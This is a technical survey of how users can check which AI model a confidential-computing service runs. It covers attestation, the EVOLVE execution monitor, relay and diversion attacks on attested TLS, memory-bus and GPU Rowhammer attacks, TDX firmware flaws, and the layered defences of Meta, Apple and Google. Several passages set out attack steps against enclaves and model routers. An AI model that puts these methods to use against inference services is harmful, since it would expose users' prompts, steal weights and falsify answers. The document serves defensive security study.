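A provider has a financial reason to exploit this gap, because smaller models cost less to run. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or seeming to run, another. Suppose a provider sells access to a model called Large but sends some requests to a cheaper one called Small. Small may be a different model or a version of Large with its weights compressed into fewer bits.

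### What an attestation report covers

To know that Large answered, the user needs evidence for four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | How Small could still answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Certificates that lead up to the chip maker | Genuine hardware runs any model |
| The enclave started with the expected software | Measurements in the attestation report | The software may load other weights |
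| The enclave loaded Large's weights | A hash of the weights in the report | The enclave may hold Small as well |
| Large produced this output from this input | A record of the individual request | Only if the record itself is wrong |

Ordinary attestation covers the first two. For the third, the measured software must also hash the weights file before using it and include the hash in the report. If the provider compresses Large, the hash changes, so a user can detect the swap. A harmless change of file format also changes the hash, so the model owner has to publish a hash for every version it approves. Users need a trustworthy source to tell them which model each hash belongs to.

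For the fourth claim, the software can also hash the user's prompt *x* and the answer *y*. It could, for example, fill the report's 64-byte field with

SHA512(nonce ‖ H(*W*) ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*)),

where H is a hash function and *W* stands for the weights. The user knows the nonce, the prompt, the answer and the published hash of the weights, so they can compute the same value and compare.

Several research systems attest models, data or outputs in this way. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems, Laminator, which attests the properties of classifiers in SGX, and PAL\*M, which extends the idea to large generative models on GPU enclaves. Another system, Sentry, compares a model with a signed hash as it enters GPU memory, but does not attest what happens to the model afterwards.

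Software inside the enclave computes all such hashes, and the report covers that software only as it was at start-up. An attacker who takes over the running program can make it hash Large's weights but return Small's answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider this realistic because researchers keep finding flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the libraries that run most neural networks. They also cite attacks on routers, the programs that choose which of several models handles a request. Some of these attacks change the router's choice without altering any model or code, so every measurement stays correct.

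### Can a user tell from the answers?

A user without any special evidence could give the service an exam. Suppose Large answers a proportion *p* of some set of questions correctly and Small a lower proportion *q*. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the user needs about

*n* = (1.645 · (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*p* − *q*))²

questions. If Large scores 80% and Small 75%, that is about 750. If Small is a well-compressed copy that scores 79%, the number rises to about 17,600.

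The provider can make its cheating harder to detect by cheating less often. If it sends only a tenth of requests to the model that scores 75%, the average score drops by half a percentage point, and the user needs about 70,000 questions to detect the drop. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to Large.

A user who has a copy of Large can do better by comparing the wording of the service's answers with that of the copy's, or the probabilities of individual tokens if the service reveals them. That works for models anyone can download. With a proprietary model, the user can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, and an honest update would look like a substitution. Both methods show how the service behaves on average, but checking whether Large wrote one particular medical answer requires evidence about that request.

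### Recording what the program does

A proof of execution supplies such evidence. It requires a trusted component to show that a particular operation ran and that nothing except its latest run affected the output. Most earlier designs were for microcontrollers and used hardware features that servers lack. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware isolates the machine as a whole, but it doesn't isolate Large, Small and the component that monitors them from one another. EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, adds this isolation in software.

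1. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program. It redirects almost every write to memory through a monitor, leaving out only writes to the stack, which holds a function's local variables. It does the same with indirect calls, in which the program looks up the address of the next function while it runs.
2. At start-up, Intel's TDX module measures the virtual firmware, which contains the monitor, and the firmware measures the rewritten program. Each model has its own section of memory. Library code that several models use has another.
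3. The user names a model and sends an input. The monitor stores the request, authorises that model alone to write the output, and assigns the shared library to it.
4. While the model runs, the monitor checks the source and destination of each write. It blocks writes to the stored input or to its own records, and it blocks writes to the output by any code other than the authorised model and its library.
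5. The monitor also blocks indirect calls to its internal functions. If the program makes an indirect call to a different model, the call goes ahead but counts as a violation.
6. When the model finishes, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the hardware report. The flags state that the operation began, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden call occurred. The evidence is valid only if all four equal 1.

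If a user requests Large but a corrupted router lets Small write the answer, the write comes from an address outside Large's section. The monitor blocks the write and clears a flag, and the user sees the cleared flag in the report.

#### What EVOLVE costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on an Intel TDX server with two kinds of classifier. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple comparisons, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Requests to a four-layer network for breast cancer data took 3.73 times as long, the largest increase.

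Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, whatever the model. Networks that do little arithmetic between writes therefore slow down most, and the largest network in the tests took only 1.31 times as long. No request took more than 1.9 milliseconds longer. These times include about 0.02 milliseconds for the hardware report, but apparently not the quoting enclave's signature, which a remote user also needs.

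#### What the proofs cover

The monitor's basic checks have computer-checked mathematical proofs written in the language F\*. The proofs show, for example, that the function for locating an address never assigns it to the wrong section, and that a failed flag never appears as a passing one. They do not cover the rest of the monitor or the modified compiler, and they assume that the tools that turn the F\* code into a running program work correctly.

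EVOLVE excludes side channels, physical attacks and denial of service, and it trusts the processor and the TDX module. Its list of violations covers writes to the input, the output and the monitor's records, but not writes to a model's weights. If the weights were in writable memory, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the program could apparently replace them after start-up and leave all four flags at 1. Keeping the weights in read-only memory would prevent this.

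#### How far this is from a language model

The largest neural network in the tests took up 8.35 megabytes. Llama-3-8B is about a thousand times as large even when compressed. One step in each of its 32 layers produces 14,336 numbers per token. If the program wrote each number separately, monitoring that step alone would add about 0.23 seconds per token, over 30 times as long as a B200 takes to generate the token. Writing several numbers at once would require fewer checks.

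A bigger problem than speed is that EVOLVE cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, where large models do nearly all their work. Nvidia's drivers also need a full operating system, while EVOLVE supports only programs that run directly on the virtual firmware. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave GPU tracking and operating system support to future work. For now, EVOLVE shows that a server can produce this kind of evidence, but no one can use it to check a commercial chatbot.

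### Connections that lead to the wrong machine

Even a perfect record of execution is of little use if the user is talking to a different machine. An enclave normally guards against this by creating a fresh key pair and placing a hash of the public key in its report. Attested TLS builds this idea into TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues published two attacks on attested TLS.

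#### Diversion

An ordinary TLS server presents a certificate that proves its name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols that replace this certificate with attestation evidence: Intel's RA-TLS and a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In both, the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any machine that appears to run the same software in an enclave.

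This is harmless as long as every enclave is sound. But IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a working draft, explains that an attacker who controls the network needs the attestation key of only one machine anywhere in the world. With that key, the attacker can vouch for a compromised machine and send other companies' customers to it.

#### Relay

The other attack uses a genuine report from the right machine. The attacker sits between the user and the enclave and has obtained the private key from the enclave's fresh key pair.

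1. The user opens a connection and sends a nonce, which the attacker forwards to the enclave.
2. The enclave returns a valid report that covers the nonce and its public key.
3. The attacker passes on the report, but agrees its own encryption keys with the user and signs that exchange with the stolen private key.
4. The user finds nothing wrong and sends the prompt. The attacker can read it and reply with an answer from any model.

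*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of filling the report's free field during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven allowed the relay, because none tied the report to the connection's secret keys.

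| Affected system | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing | Acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and later released a fix |
| Proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium | Declared vulnerable and archived in July 2026 |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July 2026 and moved attestation to after the handshake in September |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisories in July and August 2026, but still vulnerable in September according to Sardar and colleagues |
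| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Acknowledged the results according to Sardar, but still vulnerable in September according to Sardar and colleagues |

Meta's system had already been through a security audit. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system's attestation reports originally contained no timestamp or random value from the client (a nonce), so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely. The audit caught this flaw but missed the relay attack. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) attributes this oversight to the lack of formal methods in the review. Meta's updated specification combines a client nonce with the server's public key, which is one of the seven methods that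 failed.

#### How serious the relay attack is

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding but point out that the attacker must extract a private key from the enclave, which the hardware is designed to prevent. Their software also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker has to obtain it before the handshake ends.

Researchers disagree about whether this takes physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions about the enclave, only a physical attack could leak the key. Sardar and colleagues note that a key may also be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors signalled success while returning numbers that were not random enough, and software that relied on those numbers could have generated weak keys. Sardar and colleagues do not show that this happened in any attested system.

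An attacker who can read all of an enclave's memory does not need a relay, since the prompt is in the same memory. The attack matters more when a narrower leak, such as a side channel in the encryption code, reveals only the key. The attacker can then use a relay to read the whole conversation and control the answers. The flaw's official severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is therefore a reason to fix it, but it does not mean that such attacks are easy.

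#### Two attacks, two remedies

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presents both attacks as a single vulnerability, but they need different fixes. The enclave can stop a relay by attesting after the handshake. Both ends of a TLS connection can derive the same number from the connection's secret keys, and the enclave includes this number in its report. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the user and another to the enclave, with different secrets, so the number in the report does not match the user's. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes a change of this kind in version 0.9.0, which replaced the vulnerable versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

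That does not stop a diversion, because someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing the right number. The user also has to know whose machine it is. *TEE Anchor* proposes tying each machine to a known organisation, which helps if that organisation keeps physical attackers away from its servers. TLSLatch, from *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), ties the attestation to the current connection and keeps a separate check of the service's identity. It works with unmodified applications.

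Having the hardware sign hashes of the input and output would limit the damage from a relay. An attacker with only the connection key could still read the prompt, but could not replace Large's answer, because the replacement would not match the signed hash. The hashes would not help against an attacker with an attestation key, who could sign new ones.

### Evidence that needs no enclave

Cryptographic proofs and recomputation can both show which model produced an answer without relying on a chip maker. They differ in how much computation they require and in who can see the weights.

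#### Zero-knowledge proofs

The provider first commits to Large by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced this output from this input. If Small generated the answer, the provider could not produce a valid proof in any realistic amount of time. The user doesn't need to have the weights or trust the provider's hardware, and checking the proof normally takes far less computation than running the model.

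Such a proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that people often use the term for proofs that are only succinct, meaning short and quick to check. A succinct proof can leak information about the weights, so a company with a secret model has to make sure the proof is also zero-knowledge.

These proofs require a lot of computation from the provider. In the VeriAttn tests described earlier, zkLLM took about 100 times as long as checking the GPU from inside an enclave. For proofs about training, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that needs 518 to 4,200 times the training time of logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning, though that figure is of little use for estimating the time needed to prove a single answer. At a hundredfold slowdown, a provider might prove an occasional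 disputed decision but could hardly prove every message in a chat.

These zero-knowledge proofs protect the owner's weights from the user, but they also leave the user's prompt exposed to the provider, which has to read it to run the model.

#### Recomputation

A checker with a copy of Large can run the prompt again. This takes about one extra inference per answer, and often less, because the checker already has the complete answer and can process its tokens together instead of generating them one by one. Blockchains use the same principle when several computers run a program and agree on the result.

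The checker need not repeat everything. If it picks a fraction *f* of answers at random and the provider has substituted Small on *m* requests, the provider escapes detection with probability

(1 − *f*)*ᵐ*.

When the checker repeats 1% of the answers, a provider that cheats 300 times has about a 5% chance of going undetected, compared with 99% for a provider that cheats once. Spot checks deter a company from routinely substituting models to save money, but they offer little protection against someone falsifying one important answer. They also require the provider to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker will repeat.

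Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the provider has to record the random numbers it used. Even with the same random numbers, machines running the correct model may round differently and occasionally pick different tokens. A checker has to allow for these small differences, so a lightly compressed copy of Large may also pass the check.

Recomputation reveals more than a zero-knowledge proof, because the checker needs the weights, the prompt and the answer. This does not matter if the model is public and the prompt is not sensitive. But a company that keeps its weights secret would have to trust an auditor with them, and its users would have to accept that the auditor reads some of their conversations. The auditor could keep the weights and conversations secret by running the checks inside an enclave, but then the evidence again depends on trusting the hardware.

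## What happens when the hardware or firmware under the enclave fails?

All the evidence an enclave produces depends on the processor keeping its keys secret, memory returning the right data, and the firmware having no serious flaws. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that each of these can fail in current hardware.

### The price of larger memory

Early SGX processors protected memory against both hostile software and people who tampered with the memory chips. Every write advanced a counter used in the encryption, so the same value was encrypted differently each time. A tree of further counters protected these counters, and the top of the tree stayed inside the processor.

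*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, explains why Intel gave this up on servers. Each extra level of the tree covers eight times as much memory, but the tree takes up space, and the processor has to fetch several levels of it to check the data it reads. Without the tree, the limit on protected memory rose from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*), which is enough for a very large language model.

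Both designs protect memory against hostile software. Against a physical attacker, Johnson and colleagues list these differences:

| Physical attack | SGX with the tree | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected |
| Restoring old data | Protected | Not protected |

Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. They also lack replay protection against physical attackers, which would guarantee that memory returns the latest value written to an address.

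Suppose a model owner allows a customer three queries a day to make the model harder to copy. The enclave stores the number of remaining queries at a fixed address. In this example, short codes stand for the ciphertexts.

| Time | Queries left | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 3 | 9F |
| After one query | 2 | 41 |
| After two queries | 1 | C7 |
| Tuesday morning | 3 | 9F |

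An observer who cannot decrypt the values can still see that Tuesday's equals Monday's. If they also know the daily limit, they know that 9F means 3 at this address.

An attacker who can write to memory can also replace C7 with 9F. The enclave decrypts 9F correctly and allows three more queries, so the attacker has rolled back the count without the key. An authentication code stored next to the data does not prevent this because, as *SecScale* (2024) points out, the attacker can restore the old code along with the old value.

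Such leaks can also expose a model. A timeline by the website Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing ciphertexts. Some attacks need only software on the host. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) leaked keys and passwords from SEV-SNP by using the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use a small device between a memory module and its slot.

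| Attack | Memory type | What it does | Enclaves affected | Cost of the device or setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads ciphertexts | SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses, to read and alter data | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads ciphertexts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the WireTap and Battering RAM devices. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts.

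TEE.fail, published in October 2025, was the first of the three to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The attacker must also control the operating system, as Schneier notes, but enclaves are supposed to withstand a hostile operating system.

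On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but it does not hide them from a device on the memory bus. The signing program ran in constant time to protect against attackers who measure how long a program takes, but this does not stop an attacker from recognising repeated ciphertexts.

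Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Johnson and colleagues describe a start-up check for such duplicates, which partly replaces the old tree. But Battering RAM's device behaves normally at first and redirects addresses only later, according to The Hacker News (2025), so a start-up check comes too early to detect the redirection. A 2024 attack called BadRAM had already used duplicate addresses to replay data and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP, as heise online's *BadRAM* reports. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says Battering RAM shows the underlying hardware is still exposed.

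Intel says the optional memory authentication codes on newer Xeons can help against attacks like Battering RAM. The codes should make no difference to WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks only read memory.

### How a leaked key leads to a false answer

TEE.fail at first breaks only confidentiality. The attacker observes encrypted memory while an Intel enclave signs something, and works out the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. The data in memory are still correct, but the attacker can now forge attestation reports and collect the weights and prompts, as with ÆPIC Leak, the processor flaw described earlier. The program that answers users then runs outside any enclave, so its operator can also substitute a cheaper model or edit the answers, and can sign matching hashes of the weights and the output.

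Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. They presented the attestation report of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. A language-model interface and a programming tool then passed Nvidia's checks while running with no protection. The researchers did not have to break the GPU, because a remote user relies on a genuine confidential virtual machine to verify the GPU attached to it, and they had faked the virtual machine.

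They also attacked Secret, a blockchain system whose enclaves all share one master key. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave, without using the stolen attestation key, and used it to obtain the network's master key. An inference service that gave all its servers the same key would have a similar weakness.

### Are physical attacks really out of scope?

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Intel notes that it described the limits of the new memory encryption in a 2021 paper, and it does not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Whether the exclusion is reasonable for buyers depends on where the machine is.

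Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is most defensible for a large cloud with guarded buildings and an operator the customer trusts. Even there, a technician might be the attacker, since Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The attacker may not have to enter the building, because a key stolen from a machine at home is enough for the diversion attack described earlier.

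Excluding physical attacks is much harder to defend when the hardware is rented from strangers. Some blockchain networks accept any machine that presents a valid attestation report, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues observe that these networks use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, while the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. One of their targets was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest operator could trade ahead of BuilderNet's users without being caught.

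A company that sends its model to a customer's server has the same problem as one that puts it on a phone, because the customer, who might steal the model, has physical access to the hardware.

A repair is unlikely soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption built into existing processors. Users can instead check who holds the machine. Under *TEE Anchor*, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the user compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and works even against forged reports, because the chip maker's certificates tie a stolen key to the processor it came from, which the organisation has not certified. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD issues special attestation keys to registered cloud providers.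 Under all three schemes, users still have to trust the organisation itself.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker can also corrupt a model without reading any of it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Accessing one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000.

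The attacker is another customer who shares the GPU, and flipping a single bit can be enough to disrupt the model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits. The exponent sets the size of the number as a power of two. Changing its highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which swamps the other values as it passes through the network.

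Lin and colleagues tried four different bit flips on five image classifiers, whose accuracy was originally between 57% and 80%. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and reduced accuracy to at most 0.12%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The other two flips changed less important bits and had almost no effect. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit, but eight random attempts were enough, on average, to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy.

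A user would soon notice a classifier that guesses at random, so this attack suits sabotage better than quiet manipulation. Attestation would not reveal the attack, because the software hashes the weights when it loads them and the bits flip later. Freivalds' check, as used in Slalom, would almost certainly catch it, because the enclave computes *Ws* from the correct weights in advance.

#### From corrupted memory to stolen secrets

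In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to take over the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can access. They changed an entry in the attacker's own table so that the attacker could read and write all of the GPU's memory, then copied a language model's weights and another program's cryptographic keys. This is the reverse of TEE.fail, in which a leak leads to false answers.

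GPUBreach also allows more careful tampering. Changing one instruction in Nvidia's matrix multiplication library reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as high as 80% to zero. The weights did not change, so their hash would still have matched. The attack ultimately gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer.

Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the computer's main memory through the GPU. They work only if the IOMMU, hardware that limits which main memory a device can use, is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that it is off by default. Tom's Hardware reports that 25 GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, were tested and most were vulnerable.

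#### Does error-correcting memory help?

Nvidia advised worried owners to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with each block of data. On these GPUs, ECC can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two, but with three or more it may "correct" the data wrongly without detecting the error. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine learning by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

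That was adequate while bit flips were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to cause far more of them. The table compares results on the same model of GPU with ECC off.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Destroys a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Access to main memory if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Theft of weights and keys, control of the host |
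| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to main memory if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

With so many flips, some fall in the same block. In parts of four GPUs' memory, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With ECC enabled on the A6000, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, so an attacker can at least keep interrupting a service.

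ECC also failed to prevent a takeover. A triple flip went undetected, and even after a double flip the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to finish the attack if the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable flips took about four days. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gave full control of all four GPU models with ECC on. The paper demonstrates this only for the A6000, because the other three were rented and the cloud provider gave no option to enable ECC.

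None of these attacks breaks Nvidia's confidential mode. That mode gives an entire GPU to one virtual machine, so no other customer's data share its memory. The H100 and B200 also use a different type of memory, HBM, and GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards in its tests. The risk is greater for workstation cards without a confidential mode, the kind of GPU Slalom and similar designs use. On those cards, a design that leaves data or weights unprotected on the GPU may expose them to other customers as well as the host.

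### Firmware flaws in TDX

In 2025 Google and Intel together examined the TDX module, the firmware that isolates protected virtual machines from the host. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, report five vulnerabilities in the version then in use. Four could leak parts of the module's memory. The fifth let a hostile host take over a customer's virtual machine completely.

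The serious flaw involved live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. Intel's module checked that the incoming virtual machine was not in debug mode, a setting that lets the host read and change everything in it. But the module did not check again before the transfer finished, so the host could turn debug mode on after the first check. The host could then read the virtual machine's memory and construct an altered copy of it. In an inference service, this would let the host read prompts and weights and falsify answers.

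A user who had checked the attestation report before sending secrets was still vulnerable, because the attack would come after the check. Only virtual machines that allowed migration were at risk, and the report shows whether a machine allows it. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

Firmware can be changed after sale, unlike the memory encryption. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities and, after the disclosure in February 2026, began a process that lets users distinguish updated machines from outdated ones through attestation. To benefit, users have to request a new report and reject old versions.

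More flaws probably remain. Two new features, migration and support for virtual machines inside protected ones, added almost 35,000 lines of code to the module. Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed the same major version and found several vulnerabilities before Google's team found five more. Google's team could not examine the component that checks the platform's configuration because its source code was not available, and the team left side channels out of its review.

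According to Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine that used SEV-SNP.

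## How do deployed services combine these protections?

Any one of these protections can fail, so large services combine several. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and Google's Private AI Compute handle tasks too demanding for a phone.

| Service | Processor | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD with SEV-SNP | Nvidia H100 |
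| Apple's PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple's own | Apple's own |
| Apple's PCC on Google Cloud | Intel with TDX, plus Google's Titan security chip | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD-based enclave | Google's own TPU |

Apple announced the move to Google Cloud in June 2026, and InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware. Google uses its AMD-based enclaves for both CPU and TPU work. Meta has published a very detailed account of its own system in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which it last updated in October 2026. A request passes through the layers roughly in this order:

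| Layer | What it protects | What happens if it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous routing | The user's identity | The operator can tell who is asking, but cannot read the request |
| Encryption to an attested machine | Inputs and outputs | An impostor can read prompts and change answers |
| Public log of approved software | Inputs and outputs, against the operator itself | The operator can run altered software unnoticed |
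| Isolation of the processor and GPU | Inputs, outputs and weights | The host can read, and perhaps alter, whatever that machine processes |
| Limits on storage and staff access | Mostly past inputs and outputs | Old conversations pile up or leak through logs |
| Encrypted return | Outputs | Others can read the answer |

### Anonymous routing

An operator that knows who sent a request could direct that person's traffic to a machine it has tampered with. To prevent this, a WhatsApp user's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine app without identifying the user. The phone then sends the request through a relay run by another company, Fastly, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Meta receives the request without the address and chooses a machine to process it.

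For some features, the phone uses the relay only until Meta has chosen the machine. Later messages may travel directly over Meta's network, which can reveal the user's address. Meta then relies on random selection from a minimum number of machines and on strict limits on retries. Suppose an attacker controls one machine in 500. A random connection reaches it with a probability of 0.2%. If the attacker could break off connections and make the phone try up to 1,000 times, the probability would rise to

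1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

With a limit of ten attempts it would be 2%.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, an audit by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) at the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how Meta could have bypassed this layer by giving one user a unique Oblivious HTTP key and recognising every request that used it. Fastly now distributes the keys, so Meta can no longer choose which key each user gets. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the protocol's standard already required a defence against this attack.

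Anonymous routing also depends on the relay and the operator not colluding. Apple's relays belong to Fastly and Cloudflare. If these companies colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that user's requests to a compromised machine.

### Encryption to an attested machine

The phone next opens an encrypted connection that ends inside a confidential virtual machine. It sends a nonce and receives a certificate containing the attestation report. The app checks the report against AMD's root key and a minimum firmware version, both built into the app, and refuses to connect if either check fails.

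The auditors found that the app relied on the version number that the firmware reported, so vulnerable firmware could report an up-to-date version. The app now reads the version from a certificate that AMD has signed.

Meta apparently remains vulnerable to the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues found, because its October 2026 description still includes the method they broke. In April 2026 Trail of Bits recommended tying the report to the connection's opening exchange, and pointed to an IETF draft that describes how to do this.

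Apple takes a further precaution on Google Cloud. It promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that attestation of any component that could leak user data will depend on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's attestation would not be enough to impersonate that component.

### Public logs of approved software

An attestation report contains hashes, but a phone cannot determine from a hash whether a program is harmless. Meta therefore submits a hash of each security-critical component to Cloudflare, which records and signs it. The phone accepts a machine only if its components have valid signatures. Meta could still approve a program that copies messages, but doing so would leave a public record that researchers could investigate.

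This deterrent works only if researchers can examine the programs that the hashes identify. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs but withholds its models and their system prompts (standing instructions). It can also delay releasing a program, typically by up to 90 days, while a security fix in it is confidential. When the audit closed in August 2025, outsiders could not rebuild the complete programs from source code and compare their hashes.

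Users must also trust Cloudflare. Meta describes the log as a simple list, without the mathematical structure that exposes deleted or altered entries in some logs. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could approve software in secret. Apple's log should be harder to falsify. Apple calls it "cryptographically tamper-proof" and promises to publish every production version of its software (quoted in Willison, 2024). On Google Cloud, Apple also keeps a ledger of all the hardware in the PCC fleet.

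Meta's log also offers some protection for integrity, because it includes a hash of the language model. A machine should not be able to load weights that Meta has not registered. But outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so users cannot tell from the hash which model they are getting.

### Isolation of the processor and GPU

Auditors at Trail of Bits found two ways for a hostile host to break into Meta's virtual machines without changing their measurements. The machines loaded configuration settings after attestation had measured the software, and one of these settings could make them run an attacker's code. The host could also supply a false description of the hardware, listing imaginary devices with access to private memory. Meta now restricts the settings and includes the hardware description in the measurement.

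When the audit began, Meta's virtual machines did not check the GPU's attestation at all. They now check it before starting the service and shut down if the check fails.

Meta also has to accept that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or its NVLink connections. Meta argues that both are hard to tap because they are fast, and that nobody sells equipment for tapping NVLink. This is weaker protection than encryption, since someone could build the equipment, as the TEE.fail researchers did for DDR5 memory.

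The auditors also warned that the tokeniser might leak prompts through the processor's cache. They rated this "informational", their lowest category, and Meta left it unresolved. That rating now looks too low given TDXRay. However, TDXRay ran on Intel processors with different model software, so it does not show how well an attack on Meta's system would work.

Apple's approach on Google Cloud covers some of the attacks that chip makers exclude. Apple includes the host's firmware and operating system in the software it must attest and publish, so a host program that spied on memory accesses would have to appear in the log. Google Cloud says the two companies developed this host software together and made it open source. Attesting and publishing the host software helps more against an operator who installs spying software than against an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software.

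### Limits on storage and staff access

Even a well-isolated machine can leak data if it stores conversations or lets staff log in. Meta's virtual machines have no database, do not keep the KV cache after a request, and do not let staff open a command line. Once a machine has created its encryption key, text logs can leave it only if they match an approved pattern. Before that, logs can leave freely because the machine has not received any messages.

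PCC has similar rules, but Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that undermined them. An attacker who supplied a PCC machine's configuration could write files with full privileges during startup and redirect operating data about inference to an outside server. Apple paid the researcher $150,000 for the discovery. The flaw was in Apple's own published software, so a phone that checked only whether the machine was running that software would not have detected it. But the researcher found the flaw using a virtual PCC machine that Apple provides for such tests, which is good evidence that opening a system to inspection helps.

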